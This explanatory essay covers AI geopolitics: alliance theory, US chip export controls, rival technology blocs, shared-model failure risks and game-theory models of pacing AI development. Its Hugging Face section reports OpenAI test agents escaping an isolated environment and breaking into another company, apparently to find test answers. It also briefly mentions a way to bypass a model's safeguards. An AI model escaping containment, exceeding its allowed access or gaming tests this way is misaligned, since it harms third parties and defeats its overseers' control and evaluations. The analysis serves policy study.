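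Suppose a firm promise of support cuts a state's chance of losing an ally from 20 to 5 per cent but raises its chance of being drawn into the ally's war from 5 to 15 per cent. If the war would do the state 100 points of harm, the promise is worth making only if losing the ally would do more than about 67. States that depend heavily on an ally therefore tend to back it even when they dislike what it is doing.

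The United States faced this dilemma in 1954, when it signed a defence treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. It wanted to deter an attack from mainland China, but Chiang hoped to reconquer the mainland, and American officials feared that he would start a war and expect American forces to win it. In an exchange of letters, the officials got his government to agree not to use force without American consent, except in emergency self-defence.

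Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that allies follow each other into war when their leaders think attack has the advantage, because a partner could fall within weeks and the others feel they must join at once. When leaders think defence has the advantage, each ally can wait and hope that another will do the fighting.

The crisis of July 1914 is cited as an example of allies dragging each other into war. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. On 5 July Germany promised its full support, partly because Austria-Hungary was its only dependable ally among the great powers. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. Germany's war plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, so a quarrel in the Balkans became a war in western Europe, and the invasion of Belgium brought in Britain. Historians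 still dispute how far Germany's leaders wanted a wider war. If they did want one, Austria-Hungary gave Germany an opportunity more than it dragged Germany in.

States made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. The trench warfare of the First World War had made defence seem strong, so Britain kept its army small and counted on France to hold Germany on land. The Soviet Union made a pact with Hitler in 1939, expecting a long war in the west, but Germany defeated France in six weeks.

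Allies also tend to underpay for defence that protects them all, as Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). Suppose the next unit of common defence is worth 12 − Q points to a large ally and 10 − Q to a small one, where Q is the number of units they already have, and each unit costs 4 points. Alone, the large ally would buy 8 units and the small one 6. In an alliance, the large ally still buys 8, so the small one has no reason to buy any, although 9 units would be best for the two jointly. In 1964 the United States spent about 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Belgium less than 4 per cent. Portugal was an exception, but it was fighting colonial wars whose supposed benefits it did not share with its allies.

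### Controls on chips

The United States restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology in October 2022. Such controls resemble common defence, because each supplier country gives up sales while all the allies share any gain in security. Each country would therefore rather keep selling while the others restrict their sales. Japan and the Netherlands tightened export controls on their chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American pressure.

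In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked countries by trust. According to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, 18 allies could buy AI chips without limit, while most other countries faced a cap equivalent to nearly 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has since written narrower ones.

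Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. To get a licence, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test each batch, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

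Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A data centre that starts serving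 such customers later may need permission for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The threshold seems inconsistent with the January rule, under which a Chinese firm might get a licence to buy thousands of H200s, though a foreign data centre may hold newer chips that China cannot buy at all. The remote-access rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

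Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and reports on them. The American government thinks buyers in these countries are more likely than most to pass chips on to China.

### Two groups, with overlapping members

The day before the Commerce Department released the rule, Singapore joined the United States in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The signatories all belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group that aims to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to finished models. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they also agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security.

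Israel and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and the rule affects both. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval, and lists a new licence requirement for the Emirates with an exception for pre-approved companies.

Pax Silica offers its members little protection against such decisions. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories and notes that the founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would. The US government says the group is "not about isolating others", but International Business Times UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026) cites an Asian newspaper's view that the group is obviously aimed at China.

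China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year among all of them.

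The two groups overlap. The founders of WAICO include Russia and Pakistan, but also Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kazakhstan is also a founder, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica. The technology blocs are therefore much looser than the alliances of 1914, which should make it easier for members to stay out of each other's disputes.

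### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

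The order made no exception for close allies such as Britain, Canada and Japan. The European Union responded that it needed "technological sovereignty", according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies.

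Access resumed on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate its releases with the government and report malicious activity, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). The government had meanwhile told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company it restricted.

Allies cannot easily predict the next US order restricting an AI model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two possible grounds for control. A government might restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new, which would make such orders rare. Or it might restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. The second policy is easier to administer, and a serious argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.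 The US government has not published a standard from which allies could learn which policy it follows.

Glenn Snyder's alliance dilemma appears here in a new form. The United States has more reason to fear that technology it supplies to Singapore or France will reach China than that either country will start a war. Tighter controls reduce that leakage but give allies more reason to expect abandonment.

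### How rival blocs add to the danger

An ally that fears losing access may try to build its own models and chips. In the constructed example from the formal models, adding a third equal rival raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Europe is far from an equal rival. Its leading developer, the French firm Mistral, was seeking funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly one fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor. A weaker developer may still add to the danger if it skimps on safety to catch up.

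Blocs may also share fewer warnings. If the testers in each of two blocs independently find 60 per cent of the dangerous faults in similar models, they would find 84 per cent by pooling their results. Rivals have reasons not to pool them, because a warning reveals the sender's capabilities and the recipient may suspect a trick to slow its own work. Sharing can suffer even within a bloc. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic's statement mentions no exemption from the June order for such testers.

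Resentment over dependence has disrupted the sharing of warning information before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. This increased the risk to everyone who relied on those samples to spot a pandemic.

A supplier can also use its customers' dependence as leverage. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, which are metals used in motors and electronics. Some car factories stopped work because they could not get rare-earth magnets. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted those limits in July as part of a deal over the metals. Each government had shown that it could hurt the other by restricting supplies, which gave both a reason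 to spend more on reducing their dependence.

Allies can suffer from pressure aimed at another country. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, months after American officials raised concerns about the company's Chinese chief executive. The government denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. If American pressure played a part, this was a small commercial case of entrapment, in which a country is drawn into its ally's dispute.

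### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An earthquake there in 1999 halted chip production for days and pushed up memory prices worldwide. A war or blockade could do both for years. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so an attacker could stop all the factories there by cutting off those imports.

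Some Taiwanese see this dependence as a "silicon shield", because China would hurt its own economy by attacking and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. Export controls weaken China's economic reason not to attack. If China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it loses less when production stops, while its American rivals lose a great deal. That could make a blockade more tempting to a government already considering a preventive attack. But chips are only one of China's reasons for wanting or avoiding a war over Taiwan, and probably not the main one.

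Building chip factories elsewhere would reduce the shared exposure, but it worries Taiwan because the United States would have less to lose by abandoning the island if it could do without Taiwan's factories. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half the chips America needs be made in the United States. Taiwan's chief negotiator rejected the proposal. The 1954 US defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed in 1980, and the United States has since usually avoided saying whether it would fight for the island, a policy meant to deter China without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence.

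### How blocs can make restraint easier

If 30 states negotiate separately, they form 435 pairs, each with its own grievances, whereas two blocs form only one pair. NATO and the Warsaw Pact used this advantage in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which allowed each side 20,000 tanks and left the members to divide them up. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, ending the balance on which the treaty rested. Pax Silica and WAICO are looser than either alliance was, so neither bloc's leader can promise much on its members' behalf.

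Common standards are a more modest benefit. If the members of a bloc require the same safety tests, a developer cannot avoid them by moving to another member country, and it has to prepare for only one set. So far, Pax Silica has leaned towards lighter regulation. One of its proposed working groups is for "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and The National quotes Jacob Helberg, Pax Silica's American organiser, as urging governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

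Blocs can also make the supply of chips easier to monitor. Under the November rule, exempt American companies in the five newly listed countries must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Records like these could later help governments check compliance with an agreement to limit large training runs.

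Monitoring who has how much computing power is practical partly because so few companies make the chips. A world with several independent chip industries would be less exposed to a crisis over Taiwan, but its governments would find this monitoring harder.

### Whether export controls buy time

Some of the best evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese firms have also been willing to rent chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were as good. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he is defending his government's policy.

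Some restricted technology also gets past export controls. American agencies suspect the company Megaspeed of smuggling technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Smuggled chips are more expensive and less reliable for Chinese buyers, so controls can still slow those buyers even when some chips get through.

Opponents of the controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Nvidia stated in its annual report that its exclusion from China had helped rivals build larger networks of customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell in China, so it is no more neutral than Bessent. InfoCom also reports that Huawei has presented a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. Bessent himself said that China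 had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply. But China began subsidising a domestic chip industry years before 2022, so the controls may have sped up that policy but did not start it.

Supporters and critics of export controls can both be right, because controls could reduce China's computing power at first but increase it later. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China would start with 100 units of computing power, growing by 30 per cent a year. With controls it would start with 40, growing by 60 per cent a year because domestic chipmakers would have the market to themselves. China would then have less computing power with controls than without them for about four and a half years, and more after that. Nobody knows the real growth rates, but the example shows why people who expect dangerous AI soon tend to favour controls more than those who expect it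 in the 2040s.

Frequent changes in export policy may combine the disadvantages of restricting sales and allowing them. A customer that has lost its supply once will keep building a substitute even after sales resume. Licences for the H200 therefore give China more computing power without restoring much of its dependence on American chips, which would be hard to regain through any later concession.

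The effect on cooperation is less clear. Xi has objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes chip controls as an unresolved dispute. Yet the two presidents met three days after the November rule appeared and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Controls have evidently not prevented all agreement. They might even help in negotiations, but only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for something and China believes it will.

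Controls have probably slowed China's access to computing power. It is much less certain that they have made AI safer, because that depends on whether American firms use the extra time to work on safeguards.

### Choices for middle powers

Middle powers are states with money, skills or key industries but no leading AI developer. Joining a bloc gives them access and perhaps some influence, but Singapore's signature did not keep it off the licence list. They can instead deal with both sides, as Kazakhstan does, but one supplier may cut a country off for dealing with the other, so the two risks are not independent. If they were, and each supplier had a 5 per cent chance of cutting the country off in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be only 0.25 per cent.

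Most countries cannot build a full national AI industry. They can run open models, which anyone can download, on their own computers for much less. A foreign government cannot withdraw a copy that a hospital already holds, but it can block access to improved versions, and the hospital has to maintain the copy's safeguards itself.

Some middle powers have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory used with those chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. If these three countries acted together, they could ask for both notice before any future suspension and continued access for their safety testers. The free-rider problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described would still apply, because each country would prefer to let the others risk a quarrel with Washington.

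## How the four contests feed one another

A rule on chip exports belongs to the contest for allies, but it also moves share prices, makes headlines and limits the weapons a rival can build. Pressure in one contest can therefore raise pressure in the others. Without such links, the joint risk would be slightly smaller than the sum of the four separate risks. If each contest had an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18.5 per cent, not 20.

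A constructed example shows how links can push the joint risk well above the sum. Suppose each contest generates 10 units of pressure by itself and passes a fraction m of its intensity to each of the other three. If m is 0.2, each contest receives 2 units from each of the others, or 6 in total. That increase passes on in turn and adds 3.6 more, and each later round adds 60 per cent of the one before. The pressure in each contest approaches

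10 × 1/(1 − 3m)

which is 25 units, so the links multiply the pressure by 2.5. If m is 0.3, the multiplier is 10. At one third, every round adds as much as the last and nothing settles, as in Richardson's arms race once reactions match restraint. If the chance of disaster rises in proportion to pressure, a multiplier of 2.5 turns each 5 per cent risk into 12.5 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster then rises to 41 per cent.

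The example also suggests that cutting the links between contests can reduce pressure more than calming one of them. When m is 0.3, the total pressure across the four contests is 400 units. Halving the pressure that one contest generates by itself lowers the total to 350. Cutting that contest's links with the other three instead lowers the total to 85, even if the contest still generates as much pressure by itself as before.

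No one has measured these fractions. Military rivalry and competition for users share no common unit of measurement, and the links surely differ in strength and change over time. The example shows that modest links could matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how close the real contests are to the point where none of them settles.

### Which links have evidence behind them

Debt may make developers release models faster, but this is still a conjecture. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, gives a reason to expect it. The first firm to reach advanced AI will owe money to its investors and creditors, and it may need to earn as much as it can quickly because rivals may soon catch up. In a related accusation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and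 rapid model development over safety" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has tested the accusation, and a firm without debts can also put growth first.

Military demand has a documented effect on investment, though the size of the effect varies. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced in the United States, which let manufacturers expand before they had many civilian customers. AI developers depend much less on the military. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a tiny sum compared with private spending on data centres. Military rivalry probably increases investment more by leading governments to subsidise chip factories,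 though governments also want the jobs those factories create.

There is good evidence that rivalry between blocs causes public alarm. When DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The release also affected the contest for capital. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, but investment in AI kept growing that year.

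The next link, from public alarm to looser rules, is only partly documented. American officials have cited Chinese competition when arguing against regulation, and Jackson notes that the US government, in its 2025 AI plan, expects fast development and deployment to bring national advantage. It is harder to show that alarm changed anyone's mind, since many of these officials already disliked regulation. Alarm may lead people to accept looser rules when they fear a foreign rival, but those who fear the technology itself tend to ask for stricter ones. Some go further, and Jackson mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, apparently by an opponent of data centres.

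A fall in AI shares could lead to a political crisis, but this is a conjecture based on other kinds of crash. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) found that in elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average after financial crises, but not after ordinary recessions. On that evidence, a crash like the telecoms bust would do little political damage unless it brought down banks. We also don't know how a weakened government would behave. It might race harder to look strong, or cut programmes it could no longer afford.

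### Shared models and suppliers

A single fault could also affect all four contests at once, because armies, banks, newsrooms and allied governments may depend on the same few models, cloud providers and chips. Suppose ten hospitals each face a 1 per cent chance every year that a faulty AI system will halt their work. On average, one hospital halts every ten years, whether or not they share a system. The chance that all ten halt in the same year is negligible if their systems fail independently. Sharing one system raises that chance to 1 per cent, and patients then have no neighbouring hospital to go to.

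Each hospital may still have good reasons to choose the shared system. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still lower overall welfare, because its failures are correlated (summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the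 top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and independent.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that measured "excess" agreement depends on what researchers would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for nearly all of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the harm in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would, though perhaps different people. It may also make discrimination easier to detect. But their argument about jobs hardly applies to outages or cyberattacks, because one hospital's failure does not prevent another's.

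Shared suppliers have already caused widespread disruption that did not involve AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) describes a milder case, in which an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company with more than 11,000 corporate customers, obtained limited data about some of OpenAI's users. OpenAI's own systems were unaffected.

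Data centres create another common exposure. Jackson points out that many companies' AI systems may run in the same building, where it is hard to tell which system is misbehaving. An operator who can't isolate the faulty one may have to shut them all down.

### The Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how harm can spread from one firm to others. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced some safeguards to test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on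 several earlier warning signs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed related to cyber tests. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a technology executive at the cloud company Modal as saying that the agents had launched attacks from a customer's publicly accessible test environment.

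The damage did not spread to Hugging Face's public models, and the company found its published software clean. More than 18 million people use the platform, so a corrupted model could have harmed many of them. Modal said its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI saw no evidence of wider effects at the four other services. But the agents were looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to cause damage might have used the same access very differently.

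Having another supplier helped Hugging Face recover. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. If rival blocs stopped using each other's models, they would lose some such fallbacks.

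When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role five days later. That delay did little harm between two companies, but a similar delay in a crisis between states would leave time to retaliate against the wrong country.

### Whether resilience pays

Resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it, limits how far such harm spreads. Jackson argues that it can also be a competitive advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. These accidents spread when the parts are so tightly connected that people have no time to respond. Jackson reasons that if AI brings frequent accidents, the country or firm that gains most in the long run will be the one whose benefits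 most exceed the damage from accidents.

In his illustration, a runner-up whose accidents cost 5 per cent less overtakes the winner. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and accidents that cost 90, for a net gain of 10. A runner-up that starts three years later with the same benefits has accident costs of 85.5 and gains 14.5 a year. Its total gain catches up with the winner's a little under ten years after the winner started. If the winner's accidents instead cost 102 a year, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains about 3.

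The advantage depends heavily on accidents being expensive. If they cost the winner only 10 a year, the runner-up would take 543 years to catch up with the same 5 per cent saving. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when costs are low. He also holds costs constant in his illustration, but a winner could use its early gains to improve its defences or extend its lead.

Firms have private reasons to invest in resilience, because an outage loses them sales and customers. But they don't bear the harm their failures do to others, so they tend to spend too little on preventing it. Jackson calls this harm a security externality, a term from research on terrorism after the September 2001 attacks.

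Connected firms may also neglect safeguards that would pay for themselves if others adopted them too. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost it 100, and can remove that risk for 8. The safeguard is worth buying because it saves 10 on average. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that a partner's accident would ruin the firm anyway, the safeguard saves only 7 on average, so the firm does better without it. Jackson suggests that firms could solve this stag hunt together or that governments could take the lead.

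Liability can make firms weigh more of the harm they do to others. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests, though this does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count many more. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Insurance could also reward careful firms, but insurers have little experience of AI accidents on which to base their prices.

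Private incentives will therefore probably produce some resilience, but too little against failures that spread. Protective measures can be simple, such as limiting how quickly an AI agent can act, restricting what it can access and keeping a way to work without it. Many slow the use of AI more than its development, so a country can adopt them without falling behind in research.

Resilience could also calm the military contest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient. A state has less reason to attack a rival's data centres if the rival can absorb the loss, at least once the hardening is complete.

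### Links that reduce the pressure

Some links between the contests reduce pressure. In the constructed example with m at 0.3, the multiplier falls from 10 to about 1.4 if one of the three links into each contest lowers its pressure instead of raising it.

Investors can create such a link by punishing firms for accidents. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks of its faulty update, which gave other suppliers a reason to test their own updates. But the shares recovered within months, and investors have much less reason to punish a firm when outsiders bear the harm.

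The contests also draw on the same resources. Engineers working on weapons are not available to work on chatbots, and data centres in one region may compete for the same electricity. Rapid growth in one contest can therefore slow another, at least until supply expands.

Trade can restrain governments by making conflict more expensive. In 2025 the United States and China each restricted exports that the other needed, then relaxed some of the limits in a deal. Yet Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that trade encourages peace only while states expect it to continue. Japan depended heavily on American oil and attacked the United States in December 1941, months after losing access to that oil. Export controls and the drive for self-sufficiency lower American and Chinese expectations of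 future trade, so they may be weakening this restraint.

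## When rivals can restrain one another, and how compliance is checked

Expectations about the future can restrain rivals even when they don't trade. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. But if the same two firms play repeatedly, a firm that rushes in one round may lead its rival to rush in later ones.

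Suppose each firm restrains itself until it sees the other rush, and from then on always rushes. Let w be the weight that a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. A firm that keeps restraining itself gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A firm that rushes gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiply both totals by 1 − w, and restraint is at least as good when

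3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w

which means that w is at least 0.5.

If the rival notices the cheating only after k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − w^k) + w^k

So w^k has to be at least 0.5, and w at least 0.5^(1/k), which is about 0.84 for a delay of four rounds and 0.94 for twelve. If there is instead a chance q of detecting the cheating in each round, w has to be at least 1/(1 + q), which is 0.8 when checks succeed one time in four.

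The weight a firm gives to future rounds depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. With monthly rounds and a delay of twelve months, even a perfectly patient firm would cheat if it saw more than about a 6 per cent chance each month that the contest would end for good. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when one side may soon win outright. False alarms can also end it. If they occur in 5 per cent of rounds and each one sets off permanent rushing, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average. Two firms that expect each other to rush will both rush, however patient they are.

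### Pacing when a disaster would hit both firms

The repeated game leaves out the technology's progress and the danger that comes with it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model both. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whoever caused it. Until then, a firm with capability A_i and a rival at A_j earns profit at the rate

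exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Pacing means holding the speed of capability development to what safeguards can match, which in this model is speed g. Suppose the two firms start level on the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so each dollar of present profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh express that danger as an effective hazard, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), and both firms prefer pacing, or are indifferent, when

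λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, it equals 0.5. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing is worth 0.34, so both firms prefer to pace.

They may still race. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example.

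| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing. Firms level on the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing. |
| Above 1 | Pacing. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. |

Both firms begin to prefer pacing at 0.5, and the equilibrium boundary is at the same point for a separate reason. A firm that races forever gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so it would abandon any pacing arrangement worth less. At 0.9 the firms are in a kind of stag hunt.

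Pacing also has to start early enough. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if the frontier is close enough to the threshold. Two firms that are level keep racing if they are already too far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 was too low to sustain pacing before, but now it is high enough to rule out racing at all times. Stafford and colleagues found that safety work could backfire by making each deployment less dangerous. A lower hazard also encourages racing in this model, but a faster-rising threshold encourages pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to it.

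Secrecy has the opposite effect. In another version of the model, a firm deploys its new capability after a fixed lag and its progress stays hidden until then, so it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 0.61 units of time as the longest lag that pacing can survive. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. At or above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal work.

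The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on where the safety threshold lies, but in practice developers disagree about both. A firm that estimates the hazard at 0.3 would want to keep racing even if its rival estimated it at 0.9 and offered to pace.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model states directly. The formulas in their full model show how harmful a catastrophe must seem to each state, relative to the benefit of a safe win, before a moratorium on superintelligence is in that state's interest.

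In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states, with little room for luck, both can sustain a pause once C exceeds about 1.6. Up to about 8.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above that, each would pause even if its rival raced, because a pausing state still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and would win safely.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If a state that loses safely still gets 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

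A pause that would hold between equal states can fail when one has a large lead. At C = 2, two equal states can both pause. If one is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. States trying to preserve a moratorium would therefore have reason to consider the gap between them as well as their fear of disaster.

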